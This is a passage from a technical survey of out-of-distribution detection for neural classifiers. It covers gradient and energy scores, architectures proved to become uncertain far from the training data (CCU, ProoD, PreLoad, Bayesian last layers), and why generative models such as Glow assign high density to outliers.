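In the small example, the gradient norm rises from 0.73 at $x=1$ to 1.00 at $x=10$. Approximate mass falls from −0.73 to −1.00, as it should, and a threshold of −0.8 would reject every input beyond about 1.4. This success is luck, since the limit depends on the weights in a region where there was no training data. The gradient norm is also only about 0.5 near zero, so the gap between the two classes gets a higher score, meaning more familiar, than the training data.

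### GradNorm

GradNorm differentiates with respect to the network's weights instead of the input. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) measure how strongly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output depends on the weights. This divergence measures how far the output is from giving every class probability $1/K$. They expect a familiar image to have a large gradient because it usually gets a confident prediction, far from uniform.

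Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that an earlier method by Lee and AlRegib used the same loss with the opposite intuition. Lee and AlRegib expected novel inputs to have large gradients because the network would have to change more to accommodate them.

The version of GradNorm that worked best uses only the last layer's weights, and its formula takes three steps to derive. With temperature $T$, the part of the divergence that depends on the network is

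$$-\frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{f_k}{T}+\log\sum_k e^{f_k/T}.$$

Its derivative with respect to logit $f_k$ is $(p_k-1/K)/T$. The last layer computes $f_k=\sum_i W_{ik}h_i+b_k$ from the features $h_i$, so the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ik}$ is $h_i(p_k-1/K)/T$. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives

$$S_{GN}(x)=\frac1T\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac1K-p_k\right| ,$$

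where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. Huang and colleagues derive this product themselves and interpret it as combining information from the features and the output. Igoe and colleagues add that the second factor is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the output and the uniform distribution. They also stress that a detector can compute the score from the features and probabilities alone, without calculating any gradients.

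Both factors change in the wrong direction far from the data. As confidence tends to 1, the output factor rises to its maximum of $2(K-1)/K$. The features of a ReLU network are affine in the last region, so $\lVert h\rVert_1$ either grows in proportion to $\beta$ or settles at a constant. If the features were constant, the logits would be too, and no class could have a strictly steeper logit than the rest. So whenever confidence tends to 1 by the theorem's argument, GradNorm grows without limit, and the detector classifies the input as familiar.

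In the small example, the features are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the last layer passes them on unchanged. GradNorm is $1\times(0.231+0.231)=0.46$ at $x=1$ and 10.0 at $x=10$. The feature factor grows tenfold, and the output factor grows by a little more than two times.

A higher temperature only postpones the growth, as it does for confidence.

### ExGrad

Huang and colleagues also tried the gradient of the ordinary training loss, using the predicted class in place of the unknown label. The trend reversed, as they expected, because training makes this loss small on familiar images. ExGrad, a related score from Igoe and colleagues, averages the gradient norms for all possible labels, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

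For label $y$, the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient of $\log p_y$ is $2\lVert h\rVert_1(1-p_y)/T$. Weighting by $p_y$ and summing gives

$$S_{EG}(x)=\frac2T\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(1-p_k).$$

Igoe and colleagues interpret the sum as a total variance, treating each class as a coin that comes up heads with probability $p_k$. The sum is low when the classifier is confident, so they associate low values with familiar inputs. They note that the feature factor, by contrast, tends to be high for familiar inputs.

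Far from the data, ExGrad tends to 0 because the output factor shrinks exponentially while the features grow only in proportion to distance. In the small example, it falls from 0.79 at $x=1$ to 0.0018 at $x=10$. If a low score means familiar, the distant input again looks more familiar than the training data.

The two factors also conflict at $x=0$. The classifier is completely undecided there, but both features are zero, so ExGrad is also zero, the lowest possible score, which marks the input as familiar. Treating high scores as familiar instead would reject both of these inputs, but it would also penalise familiar images for confident predictions.

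### When all the logits fall

The energy score grows only if at least one logit rises. Elflein proves that a simple constraint can prevent this. Suppose the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its features are never negative, and every weight in the final layer is negative. Then all the logits and the energy score fall to minus infinity along any ray where the features keep growing.

The small example can satisfy this constraint without changing any predictions. If the final layer computes $-h_1-2h_2$ and $-2h_1-h_2$, the logits for positive $x$ are $-x$ and $-2x$. Their difference is still $x$, so every class probability is the same as before.

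| | Original, $x=1$ | Original, $x=10$ | Negative weights, $x=1$ | Negative weights, $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Energy score | 1.31 | 10.0 | −0.69 | −10.0 |
| Approximate mass | −0.73 | −1.00 | −1.27 | −1.00 |
| GradNorm | 0.46 | 10.0 | 0.46 | 10.0 |
| ExGrad | 0.79 | 0.0018 | 0.79 | 0.0018 |

The classifier is just as overconfident as before, but its energy score now falls with distance, as outlier detection requires. Approximate mass has also changed direction, but for the worse, since the distant input now scores higher than the training data. GradNorm and ExGrad are unchanged because they depend only on the features and the probabilities.

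The new density is also proper, with $Z=3$, but it peaks at $x=0$, between the classes, where it is about four times as high as at the training data. The finite $Z$ doesn't contradict Fuchsgruber and colleagues, because their integral includes negative feature values, which a ReLU never produces. In networks with more inputs, Elflein's condition that the features keep growing also matters, because if they stop growing throughout a cone of directions, the energy score levels off there and $Z$ is infinite again.

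Layer normalisation changes all four scores because it fixes the length of the feature vector. If it comes just before the last layer, the energy score, GradNorm and ExGrad are bounded. In the small example, they are constant for positive $x$, at 1.13, 1.52 and 0.84 respectively. The input gradient there is zero, so approximate mass takes its highest possible value. In larger networks, the input gradient usually shrinks towards zero with distance, so very distant inputs get approximate mass scores that indicate high familiarity.

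### What a score can repair

An upper threshold on the energy score or GradNorm can catch distant inputs, as can one on the gap between the top two logits. In the original example, accepting only energy scores up to 2 would reject every input beyond 1.85. However, a tight threshold also rejects the clearest familiar images, and a loose one may never catch a valid photograph.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues instead correct the energy score using the training data. They fit a normal distribution to each class's features and add its log-density, multiplied by a positive constant, to that class's logit before computing the score. The log-density falls with the square of the distance in feature space, so it eventually outweighs any linear growth in the logits. They prove that the corrected density has a finite integral over feature space and tends to zero as the features grow.

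The small example uses unit variances, class means of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a multiplier of 1. Apart from a constant, the corrected score is 1.13 at $x=1$ and −30.5 at $x=10$.

They tested the correction on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. On one citation network, CoraML, the plain energy score had an AUROC of 0.899 for detecting papers from classes left out of training. When they replaced some papers' word features with Gaussian noise, which made those papers much more distant outliers, the AUROC was only 0.257, far worse than chance. Their full method, which also combines energies from different scales of the graph, reached 0.916 on the left-out classes and 0.864 on the noise. In a separate comparison, removing just the normal-distribution term cut the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 0.898 to 0.014, so that term provided nearly all the protection.

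The corrected score, like the energy score, GradNorm and ExGrad, depends on the input only through the features. If an outlier has the same features as a familiar image, it also has the same logits, so none of these scores can separate the two. Approximate mass could in principle differ between them, because it also depends on how the features respond to changes in the input.

None of these scores changes the classifier's probabilities. At $x=10$ a detector with the corrected score rejects the input, but any system that reads the classifier's confidence directly still gets 0.99995. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) instead makes a normalised density of the features part of the prediction, so the evidence behind the prediction becomes small far from the training data. A classifier needs this kind of change in how it computes its output to be asymptotically uncertain.

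## Architectures proved to become uncertain far away

Several classifiers have been proved to become uncertain far from their training data. Each adds something to the prediction that varies with distance and eventually outweighs the growth of the logits. The proofs differ in their assumptions, in whether they specify a distance at which this happens, and in the confidence the classifier ends up with, which may be $1/K$ or only some value below 1.

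### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids growing logits altogether. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training example $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Every bump fades with distance, so far from the data all the logits tend to 0 and all classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues thought this was common knowledge but could find no published reference, so they worked out how far away is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A=\max_{j,k}\sum_l|\alpha_{jl}-\alpha_{kl}|$ be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. No bump is higher than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at $x$, so no two logits differ by more than $Ae^{-\gamma r^2}$. If

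$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)},$$

the gap is at most $\log(1+K\varepsilon)$, and every class probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$.

The running example has training data near 1 and −1. Suppose each class has one bump of height 5 at its own data, with $\gamma=1$. Confidence is then 0.993 at $x=1$ and 0.523 at $x=3$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem requires a distance of 2.49, so confidence is at most 0.51 from about $x=3.5$ onward. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises the required distance only to 2.92.

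This guarantee is stronger than asymptotic uncertainty because it holds beyond a specific distance and in every direction. But the network measures similarity by the distance between raw inputs, which works poorly for images. A new photograph of a cat can be far from every training photograph, pixel by pixel, and the network would then be unsure about it too. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

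### CCU: one density for familiar inputs, another for outliers

Meinke and Hein's answer, in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, was to keep an ordinary neural classifier and combine it with two density models. They called the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). Its prediction is

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y\mid x,i)\,\hat p(x\mid i)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p(x\mid o)}{\hat p(x\mid i)+\lambda\,\hat p(x\mid o)}.$$

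Here $i$ stands for familiar inputs and $o$ for outliers, $\hat p(y\mid x,i)$ is the classifier's usual softmax output, and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, set to 1 in the paper. The prediction is almost the classifier's own where the familiar density is much higher than the outlier density, and almost uniform where the outlier density is much higher. The predicted class never changes, because the outlier term adds the same amount to every class.

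Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. Deep generative models can describe images better, but Meinke and Hein saw no direct way to control the density these models assign far from their training data.

The theorem's main condition is that every outlier Gaussian must be wider than every familiar one. A Gaussian of width $\sigma$ falls off as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ at distance $d$ from its centre, so the wider one is higher at large distances, wherever the centres lie. If the widths were equal, the squared terms would cancel, and with different centres the familiar density would remain higher at any distance on one side of the data. The starting values satisfy the condition, but training can break it, so after every step Meinke and Hein reset any outlier width that had fallen below twice the widest familiar one.

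If the running example has one familiar Gaussian of width 1 and one outlier Gaussian of width 3, both centred at zero, the ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density is $3e^{-4x^2/9}$. The classifier then gets a weight of 0.66 at $x=1$, where confidence is 0.652, and 0.00004 at $x=5$, where confidence is 0.50002.

The theorem also gives an explicit distance, which depends on the widths, the centres and the tolerance. In the example, it guarantees a confidence of at most 0.505 for inputs at least 3.53 from the nearest training example, or beyond about $x=4.5$. Direct calculation shows that confidence is already this low beyond $x=3.6$, so the bound is a little loose. The theorem applies to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, whether or not it uses components such as GELU and layer normalisation.

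Training CCU requires a collection of outliers and a much smaller learning rate for the Gaussians than for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, CCU's error rate was 5.8%, against 5.6% for a plain network, so Meinke and Hein's report of no loss of accuracy is fair there. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 25.9% against 23.3%.

Because the densities are simple, Meinke and Hein could also bound confidence over a whole ball of inputs. They took 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset and found the largest ball around each image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below $1.1/K$. Then they searched those balls for inputs that other detectors would accept. A detector failed if the search found an input on which it was more confident than on the median test image. Outlier exposure failed every time on all five datasets, while ACET, the method trained on altered noise, failed in at most 3.5% of cases.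 CCU couldn't fail this test because they chose the balls using its own certificate, so the result is better evidence against the other methods than for CCU.

### Averaging over plausible weights

The two-class Bayesian networks of Kristiadi and colleagues, whose confidence levels off below 1, have a normal distribution over their weights. With features $\phi$ and last-layer weights of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, confidence is approximately the sigmoid of $|z|$, where

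$$z(x)=\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

The numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so $|z|$ approaches a limit no larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{(\pi/8)\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that $\Sigma$ gives in any direction.

If the weight on $x$ in the running example has mean 1 and variance 1, confidence is 0.700 at $x=1$, 0.829 at $x=10$ and approaches 0.831 as $x$ grows. With a variance of 0.01, the limit is 0.9999999, so the guarantee keeps confidence well below 1 only if the weights have enough variance.

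Kristiadi and colleagues prove that treating the last layer this way is enough. They use a Laplace approximation, which fits the normal distribution to the curvature of the training loss around the finished weights. The method needs no retraining and, in the two-class approximation, does not move the decision boundary. It also adds little computing time. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with it and 1.2 seconds without it, while one version that covered all layers took 151 seconds.

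A less visible drawback is lower confidence on familiar images. A wider prior distribution lowers confidence everywhere, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose its width using both validation images and noise. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on uniform noise scaled up 100 times, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on real test images.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the experimental results with more classes vary by dataset. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method had a mean confidence of 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but 99.9% for MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.096. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well in this regime, but the MNIST result contradicts this claim. An all-layer version lowered the mean confidence for MNIST to 55.6%.

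### Infinitely many features

To get from "below 1" to $1/K$, the spread has to grow faster than the output. In their infinite-feature paper, Kristiadi and colleagues trace the trouble to the finite number of ReLU units. A unit that switches on at $c$ and has a random weight of variance 1 contributes $(x-c)^2$ to the variance of the output. However many such units there are, the total is quadratic in $x$. If the units are spread evenly and without end along the axis, an input farther out has passed more of them, and the total becomes

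$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The sum of infinitely many such units is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. Kristiadi and colleagues add one such process to each logit. It has mean zero, so it leaves the average output unchanged, and its variance is negligible near the origin, where they place the data. They prove that every class probability tends to $1/K$ along every ray from the origin. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights and uses a standard approximation to the averaged softmax.

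In the running example, adding $x^3/3$ to the variance gives a confidence of 0.692 at $x=1$, 0.682 at $x=10$ and 0.522 at $x=1000$. Confidence approaches 0.5 slowly because $z$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{x}$, whereas CCU's Gaussians shrink the gap to 0.5 exponentially. A larger kernel variance would speed this up but add uncertainty near the data. In tests on scaled images, Kristiadi and colleagues saw confidence level off at modest scaling factors.

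In practice the method averages random samples instead of using the formula, and the average has the same limit. Far from the training data, the random part dominates each sample, so each sample gives nearly all its probability to one class picked at random, and only the disagreement between samples is informative. With 20 samples and ten classes, the most common class is almost always picked more than twice, so the computed confidence is above 0.1.

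The added variance is designed to have very little effect near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added the same kind of random function to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar picture may be farther from the training images than in pixel space. The effect on ordinary outliers depended on the tuning. For CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five outlier sets was 29.8% for the Bayesian network alone and 29.6% after tuning on familiar images. Tuning on both familiar and noise images lowered it to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images.

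### PreLoad: an extra class that outgrows the rest

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, wanted to do without density models and without averaging. Their method, PreLoad, adds one more class for outliers. Others had done that before, but an ordinary extra class has an affine logit like all the rest, and in some directions another class will have the steeper slope. PreLoad squares the features first:

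$$f_{K+1}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,h_j(x)^2+b,\qquad w_j>0.$$

Along a ray, the extra class's logit grows with the square of the distance, while the other logits grow at most linearly. Adding such a class to the small classifier, with both weights 0.5 and $b=-3$, hardly changes the probabilities at $x=1$, where the first class has probability 0.715. The extra class overtakes the first at $x=3.65$, and at $x=10$ the first class has a probability of about $10^{-16}$.

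The paper proves that, for any network, no original class can reach probability 1 in the limit. It also proves that, for ReLU networks, the extra class wins along almost every ray, provided that no two features have the same slope there. This condition is too strict for a last hidden layer of ReLU units, because any two inactive units both have slope zero, but the argument only requires at least one feature to keep growing. If none does, as can happen in a dead region or after layer normalisation, the extra logit also stops growing and the extra class may not win.

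PreLoad isn't asymptotically uncertain in the strict sense, because far from the training data it becomes certain that an input belongs to the extra class. This is fine for a system that rejects an input when the extra class has the highest probability. A system that drops the extra class and rescales the other probabilities recovers the original classifier, with its confidence of 0.99995 at $x=10$.

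### ProoD: a discriminator with negative weights

Meinke and colleagues returned to the CCU formula and replaced the two densities with a small neural network. This network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $\hat p(i\mid x)$ that an input is familiar. The whole model, ProoD, predicts

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x,i)\,\hat p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\bigl(1-\hat p(i\mid x)\bigr).$$

If $\hat p(i\mid x)$ tends to 0, the prediction tends to $1/K$, whatever the classifier outputs. So the proof only needs to consider the discriminator's single logit $g(x)$, which the sigmoid turns into $\hat p(i\mid x)$.

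Without a constraint, $g$ could fail far from the training data as easily as any other ReLU logit. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by putting negative weights on features that are never negative, a constraint Elflein later borrowed for the energy score. In the last region of a ray, the features are $\beta Ux+d$ for some matrix $U$ and vector $d$. No component of $Ux$ can be negative, because the matching feature would eventually fall below zero. If $Ux\neq0$, at least one component is therefore positive, and the matching feature grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. Since all the weights are negative, no other feature can cancel this growth, and $g$ falls to minus infinity.

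For the running example, let the discriminator have features $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, both with weight −1, and a constant of 3. Its logit is $3-|x|$.

| $x$ | Classifier alone | $\hat p(i\mid x)$ | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.704 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.119 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 0.5005 |

Confidence is highest around $x=2$, already outside the training data, which is possible because the theorem doesn't guarantee how confidence behaves before it falls. A single positive weight is enough to lose the guarantee. If the weight on the first feature changes from −1 to +0.5, the discriminator's logit becomes $3+0.5x$ for positive $x$, so its estimated probability that the input is familiar rises with distance, and the combined confidence at $x=10$ is 0.9998.

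The condition $Ux\neq0$ fails where the features stop changing. The worst case is a region in which every unit is inactive. All the features are then zero, and $g$ equals its constant term, which is its maximum. In the example, this constant is 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of being familiar at any distance within the region. Meinke and colleagues searched for such regions but didn't prove that they are absent. They tried to maximize $g$ on a sphere of radius 100 and then on one of radius 1,000, taking 20,000 steps on each. Along all 100 directions they found this way, $\hat p(i\mid x)$ still fell to zero. The search is sensible because $g$ would peak in an inactive region, but 100 directions is few for a space of 3,072 dimensions.

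The constraint also limits how familiar any input can be rated, so the constant term has to be well above zero. Meinke and colleagues start it at 3, because starting at 0 could cause problems early in training. They saw no harm to accuracy from the negative weights, and on CIFAR-10 ProoD classified 94.99% of test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for the plain network. The discriminator has five layers, increases the classifier's memory use by less than a third and takes about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, including the training for its certificates against small alterations. The asymptotic proof uses only the signs of the weights, so it would also hold for a discriminator trained without the certificates.

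### Priors and learned densities

Elflein also proposed a different kind of output. His energy-prior network treats $e^{f_k(x)}$ as a count of evidence for class $k$ and adds one imaginary observation to each class:

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{1+e^{f_k(x)}}{K+\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The prediction becomes uniform if all the logits fall to minus infinity, because only the imaginary observations remain. Otherwise, those observations soon become irrelevant. With the original logits, which are 10 and 0 at $x=10$, confidence is still 0.9999. With the logits $3-x$ and $3-2x$, which give the same softmax probabilities as the original ones, confidence is 0.693 at $x=1$ and 0.5002 at $x=10$.

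Elflein's main argument assumes that the energy rises far from the data, because training by density should produce that in the limit of enough data. The negative weights make the rise provable. He didn't need them for this network, whose energy rose in every experiment he ran. But *Exactness at Inference* distinguishes what an architecture can represent from what gradient descent converges to, and only the constrained version of Elflein's network is guaranteed by its architecture to have energy that rises far from the data.

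The Natural Posterior Network also counts evidence, but takes it from a normalised density over learned features. Under its theorem, the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray if the ReLU encoder's matrix has linearly independent rows in each linear region and the density has bounded derivatives. Independent rows make the features grow without bound, and a density that integrates to one and can't change abruptly must approach zero there. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model for predicting how single cells respond, relies on this theorem. Independence is a strong assumption for a trained encoder because a single feature that becomes constant in some outer region violates it, although the proof would still hold as long as another feature kept growing.

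### Distance in feature space

DUQ and SNGP are the best-known networks that aim to be "distance-aware". As Elflein describes them, DUQ puts an RBF output on top of a deep network and keeps the network smooth with a gradient penalty. SNGP uses a Gaussian process as its last layer and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Both lose confidence as an input's features move away from those of the training data.

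That only becomes a statement about inputs if distant inputs have distant features, which smoothness doesn't guarantee. Smoothness limits how fast features change, so a layer that gives the same output for every input is perfectly smooth. A gradient penalty can discourage such collapse where training applies it, but doesn't constrain the network elsewhere. SNGP can keep distant inputs apart if its network consists of residual blocks, which compute $x+r(x)$. When $r$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, the block preserves at least a fraction $1-c$ of any distance. Pooling and layers that reduce the number of features have no such lower limit, and image networks usually contain both. The layer-normalised version of the small classifier also collapses distant inputs. It has the features 1 and −1 for every positive $x$, so an RBF output on top would be exactly as confident at a million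 as at 1.

### What happens along the way out

Meinke and colleagues measured how the confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 changes as inputs move farther away. They started from CIFAR-100 images, moved each one in a random noise direction by a growing amount, and averaged the confidence over 100 such paths. Several classifiers had low confidence at the start because they had been trained to be unsure of outliers, but they became fully confident far enough out. Only ProoD and GOOD, an earlier certified classifier, reached equal confidence in every class and stayed there.

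No theorem explains why GOOD stays unconfident far from its training data. Meinke and colleagues found that all the units in its last hidden layer were inactive in the outer regions, which leaves only the constant terms of the logits. This keeps GOOD unconfident, although the same condition would ruin ProoD's discriminator. Nothing guarantees that GOOD behaves this way in directions they didn't test.

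Rashid and colleagues ran a harsher test with uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure accepted every such input, an FPR95 of 100%, while PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% on all five of their image sets. In their two-dimensional illustration, outlier exposure lowers confidence just outside the data, but confidence rises again farther out. The ReLU theorem predicts this, since training on outliers changes the slopes in the outer regions but doesn't make them equal.

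### Does the guarantee help with nearby outliers?

CCU's provable uncertainty far from the training data mostly doesn't help it detect photographs from the wrong collection, which many users are more likely to encounter than an input multiplied by 10,000. Meinke and Hein compared CCU with outlier exposure, using the same kind of outliers to train both. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CCU's AUROC was 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.988 and 0.953 for outlier exposure. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CCU was slightly ahead on SVHN and slightly behind on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues later left CCU out of their own comparison for this reason, which they attributed to its Gaussian mixtures being too crude to separate complex images.

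The experiments by Rashid and colleagues distinguish the two abilities more clearly. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better) on the scaled noise and averaged over six other test sets, four of pictures and two of noise with ordinary pixel values. DDU fits Gaussians to the features of a plain network.

| | Plain | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | DDU | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
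| CIFAR-10, six other sets | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, scaled noise | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, six other sets | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 66.0% | 25.9% |

DDU and PreLoad both reject all of the scaled noise, but DDU accepts about six times as many of the other CIFAR-10 outliers as PreLoad does. PreLoad and an ordinary extra class perform almost equally on those outliers, so the squared features seem to contribute little there, and most of the benefit probably comes from training on outliers. The ordinary extra class is unreliable far from the training data. Its 20% there is an average over five runs with an error bar of 20 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

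The objection applies to fewer inputs than it seems to, because some inputs with valid pixel values already count as distant. CCU rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it, rather than using plain pixel distance, so a change that real photographs rarely show counts as a large distance. Fine-grained noise contains many such changes. On uniform noise within the normal pixel range, CCU's AUROC was 1.000 for both CIFAR sets, against 0.988 and 0.991 for outlier exposure. On smoothed noise with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the gap was wider, at 0.946 against 0.869.

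## Benchmark tests of generative detectors

Generative models learn the distribution of the training images rather than the boundaries between classes. Many of them give every image a probability density, and in 1994 Bishop proposed detecting outliers by rejecting images with a low density. A density has to integrate to 1, so it can't be high everywhere, and the method therefore seemed a natural remedy for overconfidence far from the data. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that modern image models often give outliers a higher density than the training data.

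### House numbers that outrank the training photographs

Their main test used Glow, a type of model known as a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network $g$ that maps each image to a point with the same number of values, where a simple density $p_z$ applies, usually a standard normal. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(g(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right| .$$

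The second term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Unlike the energy score, this density has no unknown constant $Z$.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured densities in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the 3,072 values in an image. A lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46 and the SVHN house numbers 2.39. Over a whole image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so Glow assigns a typical house number a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph.

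Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow's density on SVHN, which means that a house number gets a higher density than an in-distribution photograph about 95% of the time. Treating high density as the sign of an outlier would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 0.95, but would lower it from 1.0 to 0 on uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC is 0.55, so neither rule helps much.

Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result as with Glow from PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on, since a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589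 bits per dimension.

### Why an outlier can have a high density

One explanation is that SVHN has nearly the same average image as CIFAR-10 but varies less around it. If a model's density is a standard normal, data drawn from that density have variance 1 and an average log-density of −1.42, while data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have an average of −1.04. Over 3,072 independent values, the second set's total log-density is higher by 1,152 on average.

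Nalisnick and colleagues extended this reasoning to flows with a second-order approximation around the shared mean. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ there, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the outliers and the training data, the average log-density of the outliers exceeds that of the training data by about

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\big).$$

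If a Glow's volume term is the same for every image, $H$ is negative in every direction, so the data with less variance get the higher density whatever the weights are. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in each colour channel. The approximation also predicts that reducing an image's contrast will raise its density, and reducing contrast did raise it. However, the approximation is crude, and the derivation doesn't cover the standard Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image.

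A second explanation starts from the typical set, the region where a distribution's samples actually fall. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, although they have a higher density than photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore rejected images whose density was either too low or too high. For a batch of $M$ images, their test computes

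$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right| ,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. They set the threshold by resampling held-out familiar images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test caught 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of familiar batches. It caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Detection was harder still with a Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, because its densities for faces and for CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. No upper or lower threshold on density could separate them. Typicality explains how a model can give house numbers a high density and never generate one, but not why house numbers in particular get that density.

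The simplicity of the images may fill this gap. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues calculated that all of MNIST fits inside a set of smooth images with a volume less than $10^{-116}$, where the full range of possible images has volume 1. If a model gave that set a probability of one in a million, the average density inside it would still be at least $10^{110}$. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) similarly argues that simple outliers vary along fewer dimensions, so a model can have a high density at each of them but very little probability around them.

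Density also depends on how the image is encoded. Following an argument by Le Lan and Dinh, Dauncey and colleagues converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, which preserves the information. The conversion shifted their densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. That spread is wider than the gap in density between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

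These explanations are compatible, and a result in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) helps connect them. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density. If outliers are spread evenly over the space, the outlier density is constant, so the familiar density alone gives the right ranking. House numbers, however, are concentrated in the small region of simple, low-contrast images, where the density of a model trained on photographs is also high.

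### How JEM trains a classifier as a density model

To make JEM's energy score $S_E$ follow the density of the training images, Grathwohl and colleagues split the joint log-density of an image and its label into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log \hat p(y\mid x).$$

The second part is ordinary classification. The first is harder because of the unknown $Z$, but its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ doesn't require $Z$:

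$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial S_E(x)}{\partial\theta}-\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial S_E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Following this gradient raises the energy score of real images and lowers it on images drawn from the model's own distribution. To draw those images, JEM uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards a higher energy score and adds a little noise. A replay buffer of 10,000 earlier samples saves it from starting afresh each time. Each update proceeds as follows:

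1. Take a batch of training images $x$ with labels $y$, and compute the usual classification loss.
2. Choose a starting image $\hat x_0$ for each sample. With probability 0.95 it comes from the buffer, and otherwise it is uniform noise between −1 and 1.
3. Repeat this step 20 times, with fresh standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ each time: $\hat x_t=\hat x_{t-1}+\partial S_E(\hat x_{t-1})/\partial \hat x_{t-1}+0.01\,\varepsilon$.
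4. Holding the finished sample $\hat x$ fixed, change the weights to reduce
$$L=-\log\hat p(y\mid x)+S_E(\hat x)-S_E(x).$$
5. Store $\hat x$ in the buffer.

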